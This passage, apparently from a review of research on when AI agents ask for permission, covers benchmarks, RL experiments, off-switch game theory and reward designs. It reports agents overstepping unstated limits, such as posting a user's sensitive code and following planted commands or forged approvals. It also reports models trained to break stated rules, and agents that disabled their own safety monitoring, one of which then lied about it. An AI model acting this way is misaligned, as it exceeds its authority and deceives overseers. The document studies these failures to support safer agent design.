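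The same faults would distort training. If the environment fails to carry out an approved deletion, a rollout that asked for permission does not complete the task, while one that deleted the branches without asking succeeds. The policy update would then discourage asking because of a software bug. Before training starts, developers could approve and refuse every gated action once and check the sandbox's state each time.

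### Limits that nobody states

The customer in the retail test said no, but users more often leave their limits unstated. AuthorizationBench, the October 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests what agents do when that happens. It starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorized. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

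The sandbox never blocks the unauthorized action, but the agent can always finish the task without it. The run continues after the agent completes the task, so the benchmark can also detect agents that overstep afterwards. The simulated user replies only when the agent contacts it and never mentions the limit unprompted.

Each task puts the agent under one of 14 kinds of pressure. Five come from the user's instructions or settings, such as a vague scope or an old instruction that no longer applies. The other nine come from the environment. For example, the permitted route may take more steps than a shortcut, or someone without authority may describe the unauthorized action as urgent or kind. Two of the nine are attacks, in which a document contains a planted command or a forged approval.

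Agents overstepped in 19.2% of all runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and software. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack. The overall rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). It also did not clearly depend on whether the unauthorized act would cause direct harm.

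A single run can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times under each of the 24 combinations. In 24.3% of these sets of three runs, the agent overstepped at least once.

A model judged the runs, and its verdicts on overstepping matched a person's in 97 of 100 checked cases. It looked only for the unauthorized actions listed in each task's contract, so agents may have overstepped in other ways that these figures don't include.

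The earlier finding that agents overstepped less often when they consulted the user includes runs in which they asked only after overstepping. Agents asked the user something in 2,248 runs and overstepped in 313 of these. In 214 of the 313, every question came after the first unauthorized act, so no answer could have prevented it. An agent could therefore have heard a refusal and then done the refused thing anyway in at most 99 runs, and even in those the question may have been about something else.

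### Why an explicit refusal may be easier to respect

Agents carried out no refused actions in the retail test but overstepped in nearly a fifth of the runs in AuthorizationBench. Part of the gap must come from other differences between the tests, which used different models and tools. Zhang and colleagues also built their tasks around situations that had already caused agents to misbehave.

Experiments that change only whether the limit is stated give better evidence. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the statement of what was authorized from the prompt, and Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

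There are plausible reasons for this. A refusal names the action, so the agent only has to compare its next step with what the approver said. When a limit is unstated, the agent must first notice that its authority is in doubt and then guess whether the user would approve, often when something in the task suggests they would. An agent that has asked for permission has already noticed the doubt.

An explicit refusal may not stop an agent that doubts the refusal applies. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to check a server's free disk space, and the server displayed a notice not to proceed. When the prompt also claimed that the agent was authorized, GPT-4o, now an old model, stopped in only 20% of runs. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code stopped every time. Some Claude Code agents reasoned that the server's policy had more authority than the claim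 in the prompt.

### Training an agent under different permissions

The retail results come from models that had already been trained, and further training can make an agent less likely to obey limits, even explicit ones. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks where breaking a stated rule is rewarded. In one kind of task, the agent completes computing jobs using its own machine and an external service, and the instructions limit how many requests it may send to the service. Exceeding the limit gets more real work done, which earns a higher score.

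Shen compared the base model with two trained versions. One learned from the task score alone. The other learned from the score minus a fixed penalty for any violation during the rollout:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda I$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ was set to 1. The best compliant rollout gets a higher reward than the best violating one only if $\lambda$ is larger than the difference between their task scores. For example, if the best compliant rollout scores 0.7 and the best violating one scores 1.0, $\lambda$ must be larger than 0.3.

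The test used 24 new tasks, each with a small and a large allowance. The jobs, tools and scoring stayed the same, and each version of the model attempted every task twice under each allowance:

| | Base model | Trained on score alone | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small allowance: finished the task within it | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Small allowance: exceeded it | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
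| Large allowance: lawfully used more than the small one | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Large allowance: average work done (1 = all of it) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The third row matters because an agent could avoid violations by using the service as little as possible. The version trained with the penalty responded to the permission, not just the type of action, and used the service more when it was allowed to. In one pair of runs, it sent 9 requests under the small allowance. Under the large one, it sent 17 and finished all of the work.

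The version trained on score alone exceeded a limit that its instructions plainly stated. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the model made profitable violations in 97.9% of restricted attempts after 128 updates.

Adding the penalty late was much less effective. Shen took a model already trained on score alone and trained it further with the penalty. It still exceeded the allowance in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for a copy trained further without the penalty. Developers who plan to penalize unauthorized actions would probably do better to start at the beginning of training.

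The allowance was part of the instructions, so these attempts test whether an agent respects a limit, not whether it asks for a wider one. Another of Shen's tests is closer to a permission request. The agent submits work for review, and the approval changes the publication rules, so the agent has to renew its evidence before publishing. The version trained with the penalty on other tasks handled this correctly in 30 of 48 attempts, compared with 13 for the version trained on score alone. It still failed more than a third of the time, which suggests that conditional approval is harder for agents to follow than unconditional approval.

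### Feedback that shows when not to act

The penalty works only if the environment can recognize a violation. Praise from a user is less informative because it shows that an action was welcome but not why. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what agents learn from such praise.

Their agent read files that ended with an instruction, such as a line asking for a new file. In some conversations, the user asked the agent to read the file "and complete the task described in it", which authorized the instruction. In others, the user asked only for the file's contents. Wang, Liu and colleagues let the agent learn from different sets of conversations, and then tested it on new files whose instructions the user had not authorized:

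| Conversations the agent learned from | Unauthorized instructions carried out (of 120) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 (0%) |
| 12 authorized tasks, with praise for carrying out the instruction | 43 (35.8%) |
| The same kind of tasks, plus 12 requests to read files that contained no instruction | 42 (35.0%) |
| The same kind of tasks, plus 12 requests to read files that contained an instruction, with praise for leaving it alone | 7 (5.8%) |

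Showing the agent similar instructions with and without authorization produced the improvement. Adding ordinary reading tasks did not help, because none of them included an action the agent could take but shouldn't.

This does not prove that the agent learned to act only when authorized. The final test contained no authorized instructions, so an agent that ignored all instructions in files would also have scored well. During learning, though, the agent carried out 10 of the 12 authorized instructions and none of the 12 unauthorized ones.

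The experiment also did not use reinforcement learning. A second model read each conversation and wrote reusable advice, which the software added to the agent's prompt in later conversations. In the wider study, four of the 60 sets of advice included a rule to ask the user for permission before following an instruction found in a file or message, although no one had trained the agents to do so. Agents with those four sets carried out no unauthorized instructions and still completed at least 94.4% of authorized ones.

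Wang, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to measure the harm from one-sided praise. Averaged over five tasks, the praise raised the rate of unauthorized execution by 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points, depending on the model. With the training conversations in two other orders, the rate rose by 0.7 to 10.8 points. Nobody has yet tested whether the contrasting feedback prevents the problem under reinforcement learning.

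If it does, a simulated approver needs to refuse some requests that closely resemble the ones it approves. An approver that approves everything would teach the same one-sided lesson as the praise, and one fitted to logs from deployed tools would be nearly as bad. For the branches, an environment could use the same delete command in two tasks, one where the user owns the server and one where colleagues depend on it.

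Agents in real use have also mistaken ordinary instructions for authorization. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In both, an agent considered whether to preserve safety monitoring, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it instead of asking. One agent later falsely told the user that it had not done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be a "benign" form of over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation".

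## When asking is worth its cost

An agent that is about to delete branches from a shared server can interrupt the user, who will usually say yes, or act without asking and occasionally destroy a colleague's work. Decision theory gives a rule for choosing between the two. Most work on this rule is mathematical, and most of the experiments study clarification questions, or predictions that a model can hand over to a person, instead of permission requests.

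### The basic threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the action is unauthorized, $L$ the harm if the agent does it anyway, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the approver always answers correctly, asking prevents an expected harm of $pL$, so the agent should ask when

$$pL > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If wrongly deleting a colleague's branch is 100 times as bad as interrupting the user, the agent should ask whenever the chance that the deletion is unauthorized exceeds 1%. If the branch is easy to restore and the loss is only five times as bad as an interruption, the threshold is 20%. An agent that uses one fixed confidence threshold will therefore ask too often when the possible harm is small or too rarely when it is large.

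*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version of the rule to clarification questions. The value of a question is the expected utility of the agent's best action after it hears the answer, minus the expected utility of its best action now. The agent asks only if this value exceeds the cost of the question. A language model supplies all the estimates. It assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the possible answers, and works out how each would change the probabilities. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping.

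### When the approver makes mistakes

A real approver catches only some unauthorized actions and refuses some acceptable ones. Let $d$ be the catch rate, $f$ the false refusal rate, and $V$ the value of an acceptable action. The expected results are then:

| | If the action is acceptable (probability $1-p$) | If it is unauthorized (probability $p$) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts without asking | $V$ | $-L$ |
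| The agent asks | $(1-f)V - c$ | $-(1-d)L - c$ |

Weighting each column by its probability and subtracting the first row from the second gives the gain from asking:

$$G = p\,d\,L - (1-p)\,f\,V - c$$

The first term is the harm the approver prevents, and the second is the value lost to mistaken refusals. The table below uses the illustrative values $p = 0.03$, $L = 100$, $V = 10$ and $c = 1$. A perfect approver gives $3 - 0 - 1 = +2$. The catch rates for the other two approvers come from Anthropic's study with planted commands, 0.89 for auto mode's classifier and 0.136 for the human testers. Nobody published a false refusal rate for the testers, so the table uses zero, which favors them.

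The agent can also leave the action undone, which is worth 0. For each approver, the last column gives the range of $p$ in which asking is better than both alternatives. The agent does best to act if $p$ is below that range and to leave the action undone if $p$ is above it.

| Approver | $d$ | $f$ | Gain at $p = 0.03$ | Asking is best when $p$ is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | +2.0 | 1.0% and 90% |
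| Classifier | 0.89 | 0.004 | +1.6 | 1.2% and 43% |
| Human testers | 0.136 | 0 | −0.6 | 7.4% and 9.3% |

With the testers as approvers, an agent that maximizes this quantity no longer asks at $p = 0.03$. The deletion is as dangerous as before, but asking prevents too little harm to justify the interruption. In this example, the catch rate would have to exceed one third for asking to be worthwhile, even with no false refusals.

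The table also uses the same $c$ for every approver, which understates the classifier's gain because the classifier interrupts nobody. With $c$ near zero, its gain would be about +2.6.

False refusals can matter as much as misses. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the most informative prompt caught 76% of unsafe requests but refused 14% of safe ones. At those rates, the gain is about −0.1, because mistaken refusals subtract 1.4 and the interruption subtracts 1. The formula assumes that a refusal destroys the action's whole value, but an agent can often find an acceptable alternative.

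### What an interruption costs

The cost $c$ depends on what the agent asks as well as how often. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts each question as one unit, then adds up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to one if it is avoidable. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. A language model scores both additions. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human annotators who saw a difference in effort agreed with this measure 75% of the time.

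In customer service tests of eight models with simulated users, a limit of one to three questions reduced the burden on the user by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned without a limit. An adaptation of the rule by Dong and colleagues did slightly worse than letting agents ask freely, with a lower reward (47.4 against 49.4) and a higher burden on the user (30.7 against 29.5, on a scale of 0 to 100). The adaptation estimates how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs instead of how much it would improve the outcome, so this is not a direct test of the original method. But the result shows that calculating a question's value before asking it does not necessarily reduce the burden on the user.

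These limits do not apply to confirmations that company policy requires, such as a customer's explicit yes before a refund. Many permission requests would therefore be exempt.

Neither the budget nor the formula accounts for approval fatigue. If fatigue lowers a person's catch rate as prompts accumulate, each request makes later ones less useful. A request that seems only barely worthwhile on its own may then do more harm than good, because it uses up attention the person will need to review a more dangerous action.

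### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats authorization as a fact for the agent to predict, but a user can also create authorization by saying yes. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a decision framework for assistants that act on their own initiative, makes a similar distinction. In its equations, new evidence changes the agent's belief about the user but not what the user has permitted. An agent that is 99.5% sure the user would agree to the deletion still has no permission, even though its confidence is above the basic threshold for going ahead.

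People may also want to decide for themselves even when their answer is predictable. Someone who would approve 199 of 200 purchases can still reasonably object to an assistant that makes all 200 without asking. The formula includes the bad purchase and the time spent on 200 prompts, but not the user's interest in having a say.

Asking also affects accountability. When a user approves a deletion, they accept the risk, and there is a record of what they saw. If the agent doesn't ask because the user rarely catches mistakes, nobody has accepted the risk. A low catch rate is a reason to improve the permission prompt or add a second check, but an agent that can only ask or act will act without asking.

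Finally, the interruption and the damage may affect different people. In the branch example, the user is interrupted if the agent asks, but a colleague loses the work if it deletes the wrong branch. Adding the two harms together assumes that saving the user's time can justify a risk to someone who was never consulted.

Developers can deal with some of these problems by making certain requests mandatory regardless of the calculation, and letting the agent judge only whether other requests are worthwhile. The customer service budget works this way. Someone still has to decide which actions require a request.

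### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze a robot whose goal is to benefit a person but which does not know exactly what the person values. The robot is considering an action with utility $U$ for the person. The person knows $U$, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average.
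- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and defer, leaving the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Deferring is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0, and the same holds for the averages:

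$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Deferring to a rational person is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The branch example is a small case of this game, with $U = 10$ at probability 0.97 and $U = -100$ at probability 0.03. Acting is worth 6.7, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 9.7. Deferring gains 3 over acting, which is the harm prevented, $pL$, and subtracting the penalty for interrupting the person gives the earlier +2. The theorem leaves this penalty out because the game has none for asking. With a penalty, deferring can be worse than acting or switching off even when the person is perfectly rational.

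The theorem also depends on the person's answer carrying information about $U$. Suppose the person approves 97% of requests regardless of what they contain. Deferring is then worth $0.97 \times 6.7 \approx 6.5$, which is less than acting.

### When the human makes mistakes

To model human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person allows the action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

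where a larger $\beta$ means more random answers. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly the person's answer responds to the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. Deferring is worth more when the robot is uncertain and the person's answer responds strongly to the action's value. It is worth less when the robot already has good reason to favor one option and the person often overrides it at random. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The right action is already clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

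In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but a designer cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot accomplishes little.

Later work relaxes the assumptions about belief and error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is unsure what the human wants.

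The original error model describes inattentive approvers poorly. In the branch example, ignoring the cost of asking, the gain from deferring falls from 3 to about 0.4 at $\beta = 10$ and to about −0.7 at $\beta = 20$. Almost all of this loss comes from the person refusing the useful deletion, because they hardly ever allow the action worth −100. At any $\beta$, the modelled person allows a harmful action less than half the time, whereas Anthropic's testers allowed most of the planted commands. A model of such approvers would need to include people who do not read the request or do not understand its effect.

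### When the human sees less than the agent

Even a careful person may lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a person wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

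| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks but cannot say which code it has. For a person on version 1.0, approving would average −1, so they refuse. For a person on version 2.0, it would average +2, so they approve. The overall average is $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$.

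The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. A person on version 1.0 still refuses and a person on version 2.0 still approves, so the average rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$. This is the best they can do without talking. So running old code without permission is optimal here, even though the person is rational and both want the same outcome.

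If the assistant can describe the code, however, the person can approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of $(3 + 5)/4 = 2$. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is optimal if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. Always deferring is also optimal if the person already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. This is a reason to include the evidence along with the command in a permission request. In the branch example, the agent could give the date of each branch's last commit to the user, who knows which colleagues still need the branches.

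However, giving the person more information, but not all of it, can reduce how often the assistant should ask. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. If the person knows the full number, the assistant should ask about one kind of code and run the other without asking, because the extra knowledge makes this better division of labor possible. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also reduce how often it should defer, if those messages still don't convey everything it knows.

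### Asking repeatedly at a cost

These games end after one decision, and asking carries no penalty. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends them to many steps. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change an action only if the agent has asked. Both players receive the same reward, which penalizes unsafe actions, asking and overseeing.

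They prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent benefits from asking less often, doing so cannot make the human worse off. One condition is that the human gets no direct benefit from being asked more often. That condition fails when a user wants a say in what happens to the server, so the proof does not settle the objection about the right to decide.

The main experiment used reinforcement learning to train two language models, one as the agent and one as the human. The 144 scenarios came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks with incomplete instructions, such as placing a first trade with no amount specified. On 30 scenarios held out from training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.

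This is encouraging evidence that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to ask selectively. But the environment marked each risky step in advance and assigned it a probability and severity of harm. The agent also trained with an approver far more dependable than most people, since asking reliably prevented the harm if the simulated human chose to oversee.

### Avoiding catastrophe with few questions

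The agent can apply the threshold only if it can estimate $p$. An agent in a new environment may have no basis for an estimate, and trying the action to find out could be disastrous. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines whether such an agent can stay safe without asking all the time.

In this model, the agent faces a situation $x_t$ at each of $T$ steps. It either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe across all $T$ steps. Regret, written $R_T$, is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor.

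Their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, then in the worst case the expected regret approaches 1, and the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and learning the right action in one reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from wrong guesses accumulate.

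The positive theorem needs further assumptions:

- **Local generalization.** What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, the loss in payoff is at most a constant $K$ times the distance between the two situations.
- **A learnable mentor.** The mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with situations that come from sufficiently spread-out distributions. Both dimensions measure how complicated the policies in a class can be.

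With two possible actions and situations described by $n$ numbers, their algorithm achieves

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = O\!\left(\frac{DK}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{questions}] = O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\left(\frac{D}{\sigma}\log T + w^n\right)\right)$$

Here $D$ is the dimension of the class, $\sigma$ measures how spread out the situations are, and $w$ is the greatest distance between any two situations. As $T$ grows, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero. An extension covers more than two actions.

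The algorithm asks the mentor at random on a small share of steps to check which candidate policies match the mentor's. It also asks whenever it would otherwise take an action that the mentor has not taken in a similar situation.

The guarantee is weak for complicated environments. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent would need to ask about 100,000 questions in a million steps if one number describes each situation, and about 720,000 if ten numbers do. A coding agent's situation includes files, instructions and the state of a server, which would take far more than ten numbers to describe. The agent also becomes only about as safe as its mentor, so a mentor who overlooks most dangerous commands would provide little protection.

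*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward. Its agent works without resets in an environment with unlimited possible states and irreversible mistakes. The agent's cumulative regret and number of questions still both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

### Act or Escalate: do models follow the threshold?

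DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether language models weigh these costs correctly. A model made a prediction and then chose either to act on it or to escalate to a human. Escalating costs $c_\ell$ and a wrong action costs $c_w$, so a model that is right with probability $a$ should escalate when $c_\ell < (1-a)c_w$. This gives the threshold

$$a < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

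This is the basic rule with the chance of an error in place of the chance that an action is unauthorized. If an error is four times as bad as escalating, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

The five tasks came from records of human decisions. Models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The fifth task, a robustness check, was about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. No human answered the escalations. Each one was assumed to carry a fixed penalty and cause no errors.

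To separate caution from self-knowledge, the prompt usually included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case. The researchers then found the accuracy at which each of eight models would escalate half the time. This implies how costly the model treats an error as being:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
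| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

Neither model size nor family predicted these thresholds. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, for example, differed by 38 percentage points. A developer who switches models could therefore unintentionally change how often the agent asks.

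The models also judged their own accuracy poorly. Without the statistical rule, they were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78% only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They measured how often each model made the cost-optimal choice:

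| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen when it answered without extended reasoning, probably because turning the ratio into a threshold and comparing it with the accuracy in the prompt takes several steps. Reasoning without stated costs did not help either, because Qwen made better predictions but also escalated less. GPT-5-mini benefited from the costs alone, perhaps because even its lowest setting includes some reasoning. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so small differences between them are unreliable.

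Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, was much more effective. The examples for Qwen3.5-9B showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of escalating. They covered three of the tasks and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases, including on film preferences, which the training examples did not cover.

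The result is narrower than the scores make it look, because the prompt stated the model's accuracy. Without that number, the model's score on two of the tasks fell to about 84%. It made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply the threshold but not to estimate its own chance of being wrong. An agent deciding whether to request permission has to make that kind of estimate itself, since no prompt will tell it the probability that the user has authorized a deletion.

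### When to ask during a task

An agent also has to choose the moment to ask. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent decides at each step whether to continue or hand over. The helper is a stronger model, not a person. Let $B_t$ be the weaker model's estimated chance of success after $t$ of $T$ steps, $q$ the stronger model's chance, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over, $\kappa$ the cost of each further step, and $L$ the cost of a wrong answer. If the only alternative is to finish alone, the weaker model should hand over when

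$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}$$

This rule does not account for the option to continue and decide later. In a simulation with a low cost per step, it handed over 68% of tasks and reached 93.4% accuracy. The optimal policy waited for more evidence, handed over 40%, and reached 96.0%. Shaikh also proves that, at the threshold above, the extra cost from misjudging $B_t$ is at most $L$ times the average error in the estimate. A model that is confidently wrong will not hand over the task, however well the developer sets the threshold.

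A small test on 257 programming tasks used a fixed threshold instead of the optimal policy. Handing the task over partway through reached about 75% accuracy with 30% less computation than letting the weaker model finish first.

Delaying a permission request is useful only while the agent's steps are reversible and can still change what it asks. In the branch example, the agent may learn from the commit history that a branch should be dropped from the request, or who owns it, so it should read the history first and ask immediately before running the command that deletes anything from the server.

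## Rewards that teach agents when to ask

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent when to ask even if the agent never estimates its uncertainty as a number. The hard part is designing a reward that encourages only the right questions. Nearly all the published designs reward clarification questions.

### Four basic designs

Let $R_{\text{task}}$ be the ordinary task score. The main designs change it in different ways, and they need different information from the environment:

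| Design | Reward | What the environment needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed price $c$ for each of $n$ questions | $R_{\text{task}} - cn$ | A count of the questions |
| A bonus $\rho$ for each of $m$ needed questions | $R_{\text{task}} + \rho m$ | A list of what is missing |
| A score for what each answer changed | $R_{\text{task}} + \alpha\sum_t \text{IG}_t$ | The correct result of the task |
| A limit on the user's patience | $R_{\text{task}}$, with at most $p$ answers | A rule for when the user stops answering |

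The simplest reward subtracts a fixed penalty $c$ for each question, so the agent gains by asking when the answer raises its expected task score by more than $c$. Suppose an agent has to guess between two equally likely flight dates and scores 1 for the right date and 0 for the wrong one. Asking raises its expected score by about 0.5, so it still gains by asking if the penalty is 0.1.

For permission requests, a fixed penalty for asking is harmful on its own, because acting without asking can earn the same task score and any penalty then makes asking the worse choice. Making the penalty very small doesn't help much under GRPO. Suppose four rollouts all complete a task and two of them include one question. The rewards are $1$, $1$, $1-c$ and $1-c$, with a standard deviation of $c/2$. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the rollouts without a question receive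 an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether $c$ is 0.1 or 0.001.

Developers can also adjust the penalty for asking after training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) includes a comparison method, SGP, which trains a model to adjust its behavior to a stated cost coefficient. When given questions about financial tables, the SGP model asked for clarification on 42.9% of the ambiguous ones and 20.6% of the clear ones.

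### Prices that depend on the effort of answering

A question that users can answer from memory takes them less effort than one that sends them to read documentation. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, built this difference into a method called PPP, for productive, proactive and personalized. A language model rewrites a precise instruction into a vague one. The agent gets the vague version, and a user simulator uses the precise one to answer the agent's questions.

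The simulator also sorts each question by the effort of answering it. A low-effort question has its answer in the precise instruction. A medium-effort question is one the simulator cannot or will not answer. A high-effort question needs information from outside the instruction, as if the user had to go and look something up. The reward for asking is

$$R_{\text{ask}} = 0.05\,[\text{all questions are low-effort}] - 0.1\,n_{\text{medium}} - 0.5\,n_{\text{high}}$$

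The total reward is the sum of this, the task score, and a small reward for respecting the simulated user's preferences, such as wanting only multiple-choice questions.

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B with GRPO for 200 steps, using GPT-5-Nano as the simulator. In the coding task, the agent had to name the functions that a programmer would need to edit to fix a bug. The second score below is the percentage of sessions that required little effort from the user. A session does not count if any question was medium- or high-effort, or if the agent gave a wrong answer to a vague prompt without asking anything.

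| Training | Task score (F1, out of 100) | Low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Task score only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Task score and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% |
| Full PPP reward | 56.3 | 75.6% |

On this task, the task score rose just as much when the agent trained on that score alone as when it was also rewarded for good questions. But when the reward did not account for the user's effort, the agent asked more and more questions that were hard or impossible for the user to answer. When it did, the average number of questions per session rose from about 0.5 to 1.2, and most were easy to answer.

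The trained agent also asked selectively. It asked at least one question on 100% of vague coding prompts, up from 50%, but seldom asked about precise ones. When it had to repair the bug as well as find it, success on vague prompts rose from 29% to about 36%, while success on precise prompts fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

The bonus and penalties have less effect because the training software limits each rollout's total to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the group average. The 0.05 bonus therefore adds nothing to a perfect task score, and a rollout that fails completely loses nothing by pestering the user.

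### HiL-Bench and its planted gaps

A bonus for needed questions requires an environment where someone has recorded what is missing. The most detailed example is HiL-Bench, built at the data company Scale AI and described in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). It has 300 tasks. Half are changes to large codebases, and half are database questions that the agent answers by writing an SQL query. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total.

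About 42% of the gaps are missing facts. In one task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database without being told what "quick" means. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California that names schools in the south. The information needed to resolve each gap exists only in a hidden registry, and the agent cannot look it up or reasonably guess it. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all of this information.

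Agents discover many gaps only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it had to ask its questions after reading only the task description, and 61% when it could also access the database.

The agent asks through a tool called `ask_human`. The tool uses a fixed language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to compare each question with the registry. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the recorded answer. Otherwise, or if the question is vague, it returns "irrelevant question". If a question covers several gaps, the tool returns the answer for only one of them.

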